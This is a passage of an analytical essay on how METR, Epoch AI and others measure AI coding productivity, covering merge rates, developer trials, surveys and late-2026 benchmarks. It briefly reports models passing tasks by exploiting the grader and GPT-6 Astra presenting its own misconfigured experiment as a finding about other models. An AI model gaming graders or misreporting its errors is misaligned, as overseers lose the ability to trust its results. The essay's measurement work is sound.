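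METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. It thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems with quality and project standards, and says it is criticizing the "naive interpretation" of a benchmark score. As in the August experiment, the models had only one attempt, which probably makes them look less useful than they were to the trial's developers, who could give them feedback.

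### Seventeen lines against five hundred

The two experiments asked a similar question under very different conditions:

| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | 18 | 95 |
| Models | 1 | 5 |
| Reviewers | METR staff | Four active maintainers |
| Did reviewers know that AI wrote the code? | Yes | No |
| Average size of the human fix | More than 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Did a patch need new tests? | Yes | No |
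| Human patches as a control | No | Yes |
| Test-passing patches judged mergeable | 0 of 4 | About 39%, or 58% corrected |

The waiver on tests can't explain the different results. Every pull request in the August experiment had at least three of METR's five kinds of failure, so each would still have had at least two if reviewers had ignored missing tests.

The size of the changes probably matters more. A longer patch gives a reviewer more to object to, and one serious objection is enough to send it back. Suppose a maintainer would accept 58 percent of small patches, and a larger change amounts to five such patches, each independently acceptable or not. The maintainer would accept the whole change only 7 percent of the time (0.58 to the power 5). In practice the parts of one change are related, so acceptance would still fall with size, but less steeply.

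The March study is much better evidence that tests and maintainers disagree. But the August study, unlike the March one, took its tasks from the 2025 trial, so it is a better guide to how much they disagree on changes as large as the trial's.

### How much of the slowdown it explains

METR says only that the gap makes the trial's result "slightly less surprising". A rough calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows why the claim is modest. The model passed the tests on 51 of the 95 issues, or 54 percent. If maintainers would have merged 58 percent of those patches, the model met their standard on about 31 percent of the issues. By the break-even formula, using AI on a one-hour task saves time only if an attempt takes less than 32 minutes at a 54 percent success rate, or less than 19 minutes at 31 percent. The lower limit makes it easier to lose time, but a careful user could still save some.

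Many rejected patches are also worth keeping. METR repeated its analysis with a looser standard, accepting any patch that the maintainer rated at least 80 percent of the way to mergeable. The uncorrected gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so almost a third of it came from patches that were nearly finished.

A time-horizon version of the result looks far more dramatic. METR used the benchmark's own estimates of how long each fix takes a person and calculated each model's horizon under both standards:

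| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon on METR's main set of tasks shrank by the same factor of five, it would be about 12 minutes. With the same curve as before (β = 1), the model would have about a 9 percent chance of finishing a two-hour task to a maintainer's standard. A developer who spent 30 minutes trying the model on each such task, then started over by hand whenever it failed, would need 139 minutes on average, 16 percent longer than without the model.

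This is close to the trial's 19 percent, but the calculation depends on shaky assumptions. The benchmark's shortest category is "under 15 minutes", so horizons of 2 to 8 minutes are extrapolations below almost all of the data. METR warns that the estimates are unstable and endorses only the finding that grading by tests gives much longer horizons than grading by maintainers. The calculation also assumes that a rejected patch has no value, which the ratings contradict.

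### Is the gap widening?

In METR's main analysis, the models' merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores. The standard error is 5.5 points. A result usually has to be about two standard errors from zero to count as statistically significant, and this one falls short. It also changes a great deal with the sample:

| Analysis | Yearly widening of the gap, in points | Standard error |
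|---|---|---|
| All five models | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, uncorrected | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Without GPT-5, which was not the leading model when it came out | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| scikit-learn only | -12.1 | 10.0 |

On scikit-learn, the project with two reviewers instead of one, the gap narrowed. METR treats the whole trend as weak, suggestive evidence.

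The evidence for the average gap is much stronger. The gap appears in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The much larger figure for pytest could reflect the project's standards or its one reviewer's taste, and the study can't separate the two.

Even if the gap really did widen, the code wasn't necessarily getting worse. The test scores of these five models rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had kept accepting 58 percent of passing patches, the corrected merge rate would have risen by about 16 points a year and the gap would have widened by about 12. METR's figure of 9.6 is slightly lower, so the data fit a steady or slowly improving acceptance rate for passing patches.

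### Have merge rates stopped rising?

A more pessimistic reading spread soon after the study came out. Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* uses only the merge rates in METR's chart and describes a jump around the end of 2024, followed by a flat line. It compares three descriptions of the data, which are a steady rise, a single step up, and no change. The test leaves out one model at a time, fits each description to the other four, and measures the error in its prediction for the missing model.

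| Description | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| One step up | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| No change | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

Because the flat line predicted best, Entropic Thoughts concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

The typical errors differ by less than a point and a half, which is very little evidence for such a conclusion. A flat line also has an advantage with so few data points. Fitting it to the four remaining models requires estimating only one number, while a sloping line requires two and is more sensitive to noise. When the test leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the sloping line has to be extended back eight months from its earliest remaining point. A flat line can therefore have the smaller error even if the true rate is rising.

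The study was also too small to detect the improvement that METR's trend line implies. METR's figures work out to an uncorrected rise of about 12.5 points a year, or 7 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. With 95 issues per model, each merge rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 points. The supposedly flat stretch lasts seven months, so the claim of "over a year" partly covers time with no data.

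Readers who replied to the post objected to the choice of models. GPT-5 is the only one from OpenAI, and its poor code quality lowers the end of the chart. The other four are Anthropic's, three mid-sized Sonnet models and one from the larger Opus line. By METR's figures for the gap and the models' test scores, leaving out GPT-5 raises the yearly gain in the corrected merge rate from about 18 points to about 24. That supports the objection, although it leaves only four models.

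Another reply was that a merge decision hides partial progress. If one model's patch has four faults and the next model's has one, the maintainer rejects both. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the problems shifted from failed tests to complaints about quality, which is progress of this kind, but the merge rate hardly changed.

Several people also said that the biggest improvement came after Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder reported that the excitement about AI coding in early 2026 centered on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which METR hadn't tested. Entropic Thoughts acknowledged in a postscript that there may have been another improvement, but said that people had made the same claim throughout 2025 and that no one had measured merge rates as carefully for newer models. Andrei Maxim, a Ruby developer who has used Claude Code since May 2025, told LeadDev that the tools made fewer silly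 mistakes but that code quality hadn't doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

According to The Decoder, Becker replied on X that even two- to tenfold gaps close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. Going from an 8-minute horizon to a 50-minute one takes about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months at that pace. But this assumes that the horizon judged by maintainers doubles as fast as the one judged by tests. METR could not tell whether it does, because its confidence interval for the difference in doubling times spans more than 13 years.

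Later evidence on quality gives the pessimists some support. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, on 300 SWE-bench issues. For a fair comparison, the study looked mainly at issues that both models in a pair had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. It used two code scanners to look for likely bugs, security holes and hard-to-maintain code, and measured computing time and memory. The newer models' patches were not consistently better on any of these measures.

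Most of the differences between paired patches in one of the scans were exactly zero, so the scan may not have been sensitive enough for short fixes. A scanner also can't detect whether a patch duplicates an existing project function with a different name, or follows a convention that only the maintainers know. The result makes a large improvement in general tidiness unlikely, but maintainers might still have preferred the newer patches.

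The same experiment counts against the claim that merge rates have stalled. With a limit of 50 cents per issue, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 of the 300 issues and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. The merge rate depends on how many patches pass the tests and how many of those maintainers accept. If maintainers accepted the same share from both models, the newer one would get 23 percent more patches merged, even if its code were no tidier.

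## Repeating the trial when developers want to keep their AI

Repeating the 2025 trial with newer tools is the most direct way to find out whether better patches save developers time. METR began doing this in August 2025, but by February 2026 it had concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### A larger trial at a third of the pay

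In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report on 57 developers with a median of 10 years' experience. Ten came from the original trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

The procedure was much the same as before, except that METR paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150. The tools had also changed, because many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex during 2025.

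| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | -4% | -15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither result shows on its own that AI saved time. The change since the first trial is better supported. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the gap between +19% and -18% is about 2.3 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 40. But six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second trial, and AI may always have suited the other ten better.

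If large, old projects make AI less useful, the new recruits, who worked on smaller and newer ones, should have saved more time than the returning developers. They saved less, but the gap is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

Some posts presented the returning developers' figure as a new METR finding of an 18 percent productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against these posts because METR itself says the data are too compromised to support that conclusion.

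METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with participants and calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR is firmer in its *Progress Report* (2026), writing that the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models, though it still calls the method unreliable.

### The people and tasks that went missing

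Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks comparable, but only among the tasks developers submit. A growing share of developers told METR they would not want to do half their work without AI, even if they were paid and chose the tasks themselves. So the developers who expected the most from AI were the least likely to take part.

Between 30 and 50 percent of participants told METR that they had also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

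The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed, because it made tedious work less worthwhile. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more, but it cut the pay at the same time as the tools improved, so the trial can't separate the two causes.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they dropped the hardest of these tasks, the trial would understate how much time AI saved.

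Agents made time harder to record because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes describing it, does other work for 40 minutes, then spends 15 minutes checking the result. The developer spends 25 minutes on the task, 58 percent less than by hand, but the task takes 65 minutes from start to finish, 8 percent longer than by hand. The 25 minutes are a better measure of the developer's effort, but people who switch between tasks all day may not know that figure.

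Developers also reported that the finished work differed between conditions, for instance in code quality or the amount of tests and documentation. This could bias the result either way, since time spent writing extra tests with AI would make AI look slower than it was, while careless code would make it look faster.

### What a measured 6 percent could hide

METR published the data, and *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent analysis, combines the two groups of developers into a single estimate of 6 percent less time with AI. To see how much withheld tasks could matter, suppose, purely as an illustration, that developers held back 30 percent of their tasks and that AI would have halved the time those took. If the withheld tasks are as long as the others when done by hand, the true change is a weighted average:

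```
true change = (1 − w) × measured change + w × change on withheld tasks
            = 0.7 × (−6%) + 0.3 × (−50%)
            = −4.2% − 15% ≈ −19%
```

Here *w* is the share of tasks withheld. The trial would thus measure a saving of 6 percent when the true saving was 19 percent, even though it had correctly measured the effect on the tasks it received. METR's kind of regression averages the logarithms of the times, which would give a true saving of 22 percent instead. The true saving would also be larger if the withheld tasks were longer, reaching 26 percent if they took twice as long by hand as the rest.

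The answer depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Share of tasks withheld | AI cuts their time by 12% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | -7% | -10% | -14% |
| 30% | -8% | -19% | -31% |
| 50% | -9% | -28% | -48% |

The developer who avoided 20-hour issues that AI could finish in two expected AI to cut the time by 90 percent. But METR's figure of 30 to 50 percent is a share of developers, not of tasks. If 40 percent of developers each held back a quarter of their work, only 10 percent of the tasks would be missing.

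The same formula applies to missing developers, with *w* as the share who stayed away. METR says selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. It also says the missing developers are probably the most active AI users, who may matter most for judging how fast AI research is moving.

The independent analysis uses the tasks developers submitted to estimate how much time AI would have saved on the missing ones. AI cut the time by 12 percent on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5 percent on the others. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, as in the first trial, but they still expected too much. If the withheld tasks resembled those in the 12 percent group, the true overall saving would be only about 8 percent. AI may well have saved more on the withheld tasks than that group suggests,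 since developers chose not to submit them.

The 12 percent figure is shaky. The analyst tried several cutoffs and chose one hour partly because it gave a larger difference, and reported no margins of error. The cutoff also favors long tasks, because AI can't save an hour on a 45-minute task.

For individual developers, the estimated savings averaged 7 percent and reached 25 percent for the person AI helped most. The analyst then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and resembled its most favorable cases, which gives a saving of about 20 percent. These assumptions deliberately favor large savings, and the analyst doesn't present the figure as a best guess. Much of it comes from one developer's result, and the most favorable estimate among 57 people is probably partly due to luck.

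### Estimates from the records of coding agents

METR considered several ways to fix the trial. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might keep more developers in the study. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from holding back individual tasks, but more people would refuse to take part, and METR would need many more participants to detect the same effect. So far, METR has only published results from methods that don't require anyone to give up AI.

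In February 2026 Amy Deng tried one of these for METR (2026), using transcripts, the saved records of what a user typed and what an agent did. Deng collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff had produced in January, and calculated a "time savings factor" for each person and day:

```
time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI
```

To estimate the time spent with AI, Deng divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was using several agents. To estimate the time without AI, one model summarized each transcript, and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful part of the output. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero, as did time spent setting up agents. For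 example, a person who typed in 12 windows would have worked for two hours. If GPT-5 estimated six hours for the same output without AI, the factor would be 3.

The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. Deng treats these as soft upper bounds and believes the real productivity gains were substantially lower.

One reason is that GPT-5 probably overestimated the time without AI. Deng compared its estimates with 34 made by staff, 26 of them for the person's own transcripts. GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones and ranked tasks in a similar order, but they were mostly too high. It tended to count a task as successful if the user quit without complaining. It also read each transcript separately, so it could count work that the person later undid or had to start again.

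The staff also estimated their own speedups for a few days, and every estimate was below the transcript method's central figure. People in METR's first trial had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, so a method that gives higher figures than people's own estimates probably overstates the speedup.

The 10-minute windows can overstate or understate the time someone worked. One quick message counts as 10 minutes, and so does a message followed by half an hour of reading code without typing. Careful reviewers would therefore appear to save more time than they did.

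Transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours with Claude Code at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, where AI saves nothing. That person gets 20 hours of work done in eight, a factor of 2.5.

The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng can't show that the extra agents caused the savings, but a possible weakness of both METR trials is that developers did one issue at a time, which left little room to benefit from running several agents in parallel.

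### Faster work on tasks of less value

Another problem with transcripts is that people use agents for work they would otherwise not have done. Of eight pull requests that one staff member examined, about three and a half were work of this kind, and they made up 47 percent of the estimated time without AI. Counting all of that time as saved overstates the gain, because the person would never have spent it.

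Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, work out the difference between three measures of how much AI helps, which economists and AI researchers call "uplift". Uplift on old tasks is the speedup on work a person would have done anyway. Uplift on new tasks is the speedup on the work they actually do once they have AI. Uplift in value is the increase in what the work is worth, and under some simplifying assumptions it lies between the other two:

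```
uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks
```

Suppose a developer without AI spends 38 hours a week fixing bugs and 2 hours making charts. AI makes charts ten times faster but doesn't help with bugs. The same work now takes 38.2 hours, an uplift of 40/38.2, or 1.05. Because charts take so much less time, the developer shifts to 30 hours of bugs and 10 hours of charts. Those charts would have taken 100 hours by hand, so the uplift on the new week's work is 130/40, or 3.25.

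The gain in value must be at least a factor of 1.05, because the developer could have repeated the old mix and done 5 percent more of everything. It can't be more than 3.25, because someone with 130 hours and no AI could do the same work, or could spend some of the 100 chart hours on something more useful. Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work like these charts, where the speedup is far greater than the gain in value.

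This reasoning assumes that people choose the most valuable work they can fit into their time, which isn't true of someone who makes charts because it is fun. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord criticized the assumptions about how people value different mixes of work. Cunningham and Whitfill accept that these assumptions are simplifications but maintain that the main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

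The same problem affects estimates based on how much code people produce. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa argues, coding agents alone make individual researchers there more than twice as productive. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, his estimate is 2.33 to 2.66 times. Kwa notes that the true figure could be lower, because AI code may be more than twice as wordy as ordinary code, or much of it may be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much.

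### A survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. METR asked about both speed and value to see whether people would give different answers. Its questions about value included how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, a team would need as a replacement.

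The median answer for speed was a gain of 3 times, while the medians for three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and Whitfill's analysis predicts a larger gain in speed than in value, but METR had expected a wider gap.

The survey's answers about the past are a reason to doubt its answers about the present. The median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of METR's first trial. Developers in that trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was 0.84 times what it was without AI, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overstated their value by the same factor, their current estimates of 1.4 to 2 times would fall to between 0.94 and 1.3 times. This correction is only illustrative, since the respondents were different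 people doing different work with better tools, and people's errors may have changed since.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could examine, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It suspected that two others had exaggerated and could not judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as an increase in output than in value.

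METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the first trial and may have corrected their estimates because of it. METR weakly favors this explanation, but the staff may also have corrected too much or had work that suits AI less.

The sample also has a selection effect. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual views on it. Their answers were fairly consistent, and METR removed only 10 of the original 359 responses. But people can report a mistaken impression consistently, so this doesn't show that their answers were accurate.

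Respondents also said they would give up a median of 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. People don't normally give up that much for something that slows them down, but this is weaker evidence that the tools are useful than it first appears, because METR never took any money or tools away. METR also had an AI model estimate the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay.

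### One task for everyone, with different models

METR's newest method avoids both withheld tasks and people's guesses. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud describe a pilot in which every participant tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active work. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. That is a -45 percent change in completion time, the measure used for METR's trials.

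Since METR chose the task, participants couldn't withhold the work where AI would help them most. Everyone had a capable model, so they had less reason to refuse. Counting only active human time also excludes the minutes when an agent is running and the person is doing something else, if participants record their active time accurately.

The pilot lacks much of the original trial's realism. It used one task instead of hundreds, and participants did not choose it from their own work. The task is also the kind that suits AI best, because a program can measure how long a script takes to run and no maintainer has to approve the style or documentation. Because each person used only one model, differences in skill between the groups can affect the result, whereas METR's trials compared the same developers with and without AI.

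The factor of 1.8 also depends on when the comparison ends. If the Opus 4.6 group made the easy improvements in the first four hours and gained little after that, a slightly better model could reach their final result in half the time. A comparison at two hours might give a quite different factor.

### Why a better model is not a measure of AI against no AI

The pilot has no group that worked without AI. It shows how much more useful Fable 5 was than Opus 4.6 on this task, but a saving compared with no AI also depends on how useful Opus 4.6 was:

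```
speed with Fable 5      speed with Fable 5       speed with Opus 4.6
------------------  =  -------------------   ×   -------------------
speed without AI       speed with Opus 4.6        speed without AI
```

The pilot supplies only the first factor on the right, 1.8. Any value for the other has to come from somewhere else, and the answer changes accordingly:

| Assumed speed with Opus 4.6, compared with no AI | Implied speed with Fable 5, compared with no AI |
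|---|---|
| 0.84 times, as in METR's first trial | 1.5 times |
| The same | 1.8 times |
| 1.22 times, as for returning developers in the second trial | 2.2 times |
| 3 times, the median speed gain in METR's survey | 5.4 times |

None of the assumed values comes from this task, and developers in the trials used various other models, so the table shows only how wide the range is. If Opus 4.6 slowed people to less than 0.56 times their normal speed, a model 1.8 times as good would still leave them slower than working by hand.

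A series of such comparisons could track progress from each model to the next. It wouldn't show how the first model compared with working without AI, and errors would compound. If each comparison overstated the gain by 20 percent, three would overstate the total gain by 73 percent.

A third group working on the same script without AI would supply the missing factor. But METR would again need skilled people willing to accept a one-in-three chance of spending eight hours without AI. Those who agreed might be out of practice at working without it, and some might never reach the other groups' result, so they would have no completion time to compare.

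## Models of late 2026 on checkable tasks and on work judged by people

In the fall of 2026, METR and Epoch AI tested models far stronger than those in the 2025 trial. The models did very well on tasks where a program checked the answer but still fell short on work judged by people.

### Horizons of up to 27 hours

By May 2026, METR's older tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that horizons above 16 hours measured on them were unreliable. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same work.

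Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings. METR published the update 21 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so if the old and new tasks are measured on the same scale, doublings took at most 4.4 months on average. The earlier trend was one doubling every seven months.

Even checkable tasks need some human oversight. On the older set, METR runs each model six times per task, then uses software and staff to look for runs that passed by exploiting the grader instead of doing the work.

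The human times are uncertain, as they were for METR's older long tasks. If they were off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the size of error ErnestScribbler tested, the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler also raised a possible bias but couldn't test for it. If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and the trend would look slower than it is.

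As horizons grow, a gap between tests and human judgment matters less for short tasks. In METR's March 2026 study, horizons shrank to between a half and about a twentieth of their length when maintainers decided instead of tests. The table applies cuts of that size to a task that takes a person two hours, using the curve that fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet (β = 1) and the break-even formula:

| Model and standard | Horizon | Chance of success on a two-hour task | Break-even cost of an attempt |
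|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by tests | 1 hour | 33% | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cut to a fifth | 12 minutes | 9% | 11 minutes |
| Best public model of late 2026, by tests | 27 hours | 93% | 112 minutes |
| The same, cut to a fifth | 5.4 hours | 73% | 88 minutes |
| The same, cut to a twentieth | 1.4 hours | 40% | 48 minutes |

Even after the largest cut, the newer model scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on tests alone. These figures are only illustrative, since METR's maintainer-based horizons are unstable. They also assume tasks that would take a newcomer two hours. If a maintainer's two-hour task would take a newcomer ten hours, the 73 percent would fall to 35 percent.

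### Tasks that METR's staff had to judge

METR's update also included tasks without an answer key. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a rating of "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so clearing the bar evidently didn't mean that METR found a design useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

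One likely reason is that companies train models largely on work that a program can grade. Such training is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

The scores come from the people who would have used the evaluations, so they are a realistic test of usefulness. But two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

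The tasks also differ in subject. Designing an evaluation may be harder for a model than fixing software, however the work is graded. To isolate the effect of grading, researchers have to grade the same work both automatically and by human review, as METR did with pull requests in August 2025 and March 2026. Although those experiments tested older models, they are still better evidence about the grading gap in programming than this comparison is.

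### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Models have to find background information and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch scores the results on a rubric of requirements that it would also apply to a person's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

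The first round of *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) covered five categories of task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The score doesn't mean the models were 65 percent of the way to automating the job, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

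GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. A program that only checked whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have missed the mistake. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still crowded a chart with information, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis.

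*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. None of the six met the employee standard.

The benchmarks and the work tasks can agree on which model is best. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's tasks and was then also the highest scorer on the index. The index may be good at identifying the stronger model without showing whether it is good enough to work unsupervised.

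Epoch's standard is strict, and some human work might also fail to meet it. When METR showed maintainers fixes that their projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68 percent. Epoch also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task is sensible for a test of what AI still can't do, but the average score will understate progress if Epoch keeps dropping tasks as models master them.

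### Requests from employees at OpenAI and Google

Staff at AI companies give models a much wider range of work than any test covers. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam estimates that the best models in September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

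The 26.7-hour figure is too high a starting point. Naam inferred it from benchmark scores, whereas METR's longest measured horizon is about the same length at a success rate of only 50 percent. METR's 80 percent horizons were originally about a fifth as long as its 50 percent ones. Dividing 27 hours by five gives about 5.4 hours, which reduces the gap with OpenAI's figure from 133-fold to about 27-fold.

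Some of the remaining gap could come from requests that no one could complete. Naam's article also discusses this objection. Suppose 15 percent of employees' requests are impossible, perhaps because they leave out necessary information. To succeed 80 percent of the time overall, a model would have to complete 94 percent of the rest (0.80/0.85). With β at 1, that alone would cut the 80 percent horizon to a quarter of its length. A factor of about seven would still need another explanation, such as missing context or employees who judge work more strictly than a program does.

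### How often projects merge agents' pull requests

Merge decisions in live projects are the largest source of human judgments about AI-written code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) counts 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Projects merged 71.5 percent, closed 21.6 percent without merging and had not yet decided on the rest. The merge rate is much higher than the 39 percent of test-passing patches that maintainers accepted in METR's March study.

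One product accounts for much of the difference. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers the same number of pull requests, of which 21,799 came from OpenAI's Codex. Projects merged 82.6 percent of the Codex pull requests, compared with 53.8 percent of those from the agent Devin and 43.0 percent of those from GitHub Copilot. If the two studies use the same data, projects merged only about 51 percent of the pull requests from the four agents other than Codex.

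The kind of change matters too:

| Type of change | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% |
| Automatic checks (continuous integration) | 79% |
| Build settings | 74% |
| Bug fixes | 64% |
| Performance | 55% |

Bug fixes are the closest match to SWE-bench Verified, and agents did worse on them than on documentation or build settings.

Developers also choose which agent work becomes a pull request. Suppose a developer gives an agent 100 issues, discards 40 of the results, repairs 20 of the rest and submits all 60. If the project merges 45 of them, the public merge rate is 75 percent. But the agent produced mergeable code on at most 45 of the 100 issues, and on only 30 if the developer had repaired 15 of the merged changes. The 40 discarded attempts and the time spent on repairs don't appear in any public record.

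An agent that opens a pull request as soon as it starts work will show more of its failures than one whose user looks at the code first. This could produce a large gap in merge rates between two equally good agents. Some reviews also seem to have been light, since projects typically decided on a Codex pull request in less than an hour, compared with a median of 13 hours for Copilot and 9 for Devin. Some authors may have merged their own agents' changes, or checked them before submitting.

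*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimated merge probabilities with a mixed model, a regression that can allow for differences between groups of observations. Claude led with 84.3 percent, and Codex had 73.5 percent. Because the ranking of agents depends on the sample and the adjustment, raw merge rates are a poor guide to which agent writes better code.

Comparing agents' pull requests with human ones removes some of these problems. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites Watanabe and colleagues, who found that projects merged pull requests written with Claude Code less often than those the same developers wrote themselves. This comparison holds the developer and project constant, but developers chose which tasks to give the agent. If they gave it easier ones, the gap on equally hard tasks would be larger.

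A rejected pull request doesn't always contain bad code either. The same paper cites a study in which the main reasons for rejection included reviewers who stopped responding and pull requests that duplicated other people's work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes research on 659,501 pull requests from before coding agents existed, where a contributor's earlier contact with a project helped a change get accepted more than including tests did. An agent run by a stranger to the project could therefore have a low merge rate even if its code is good.

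Researchers have begun to look at what happens after a merge. *Merged, Not Measured* examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that a merge indicated little about the quality of the resulting code. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that projects later reverted (undid) 6.1 percent of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for human ones. This is evidence against the idea that quick merges let in a lot of broken code, although projects may also be less likely to revert small or unimportant changes.

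Kraishan's pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, which includes the period of METR's trial. The results are therefore useful for comparison with the trial, but a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### From benchmark gains to faster research at Anthropic

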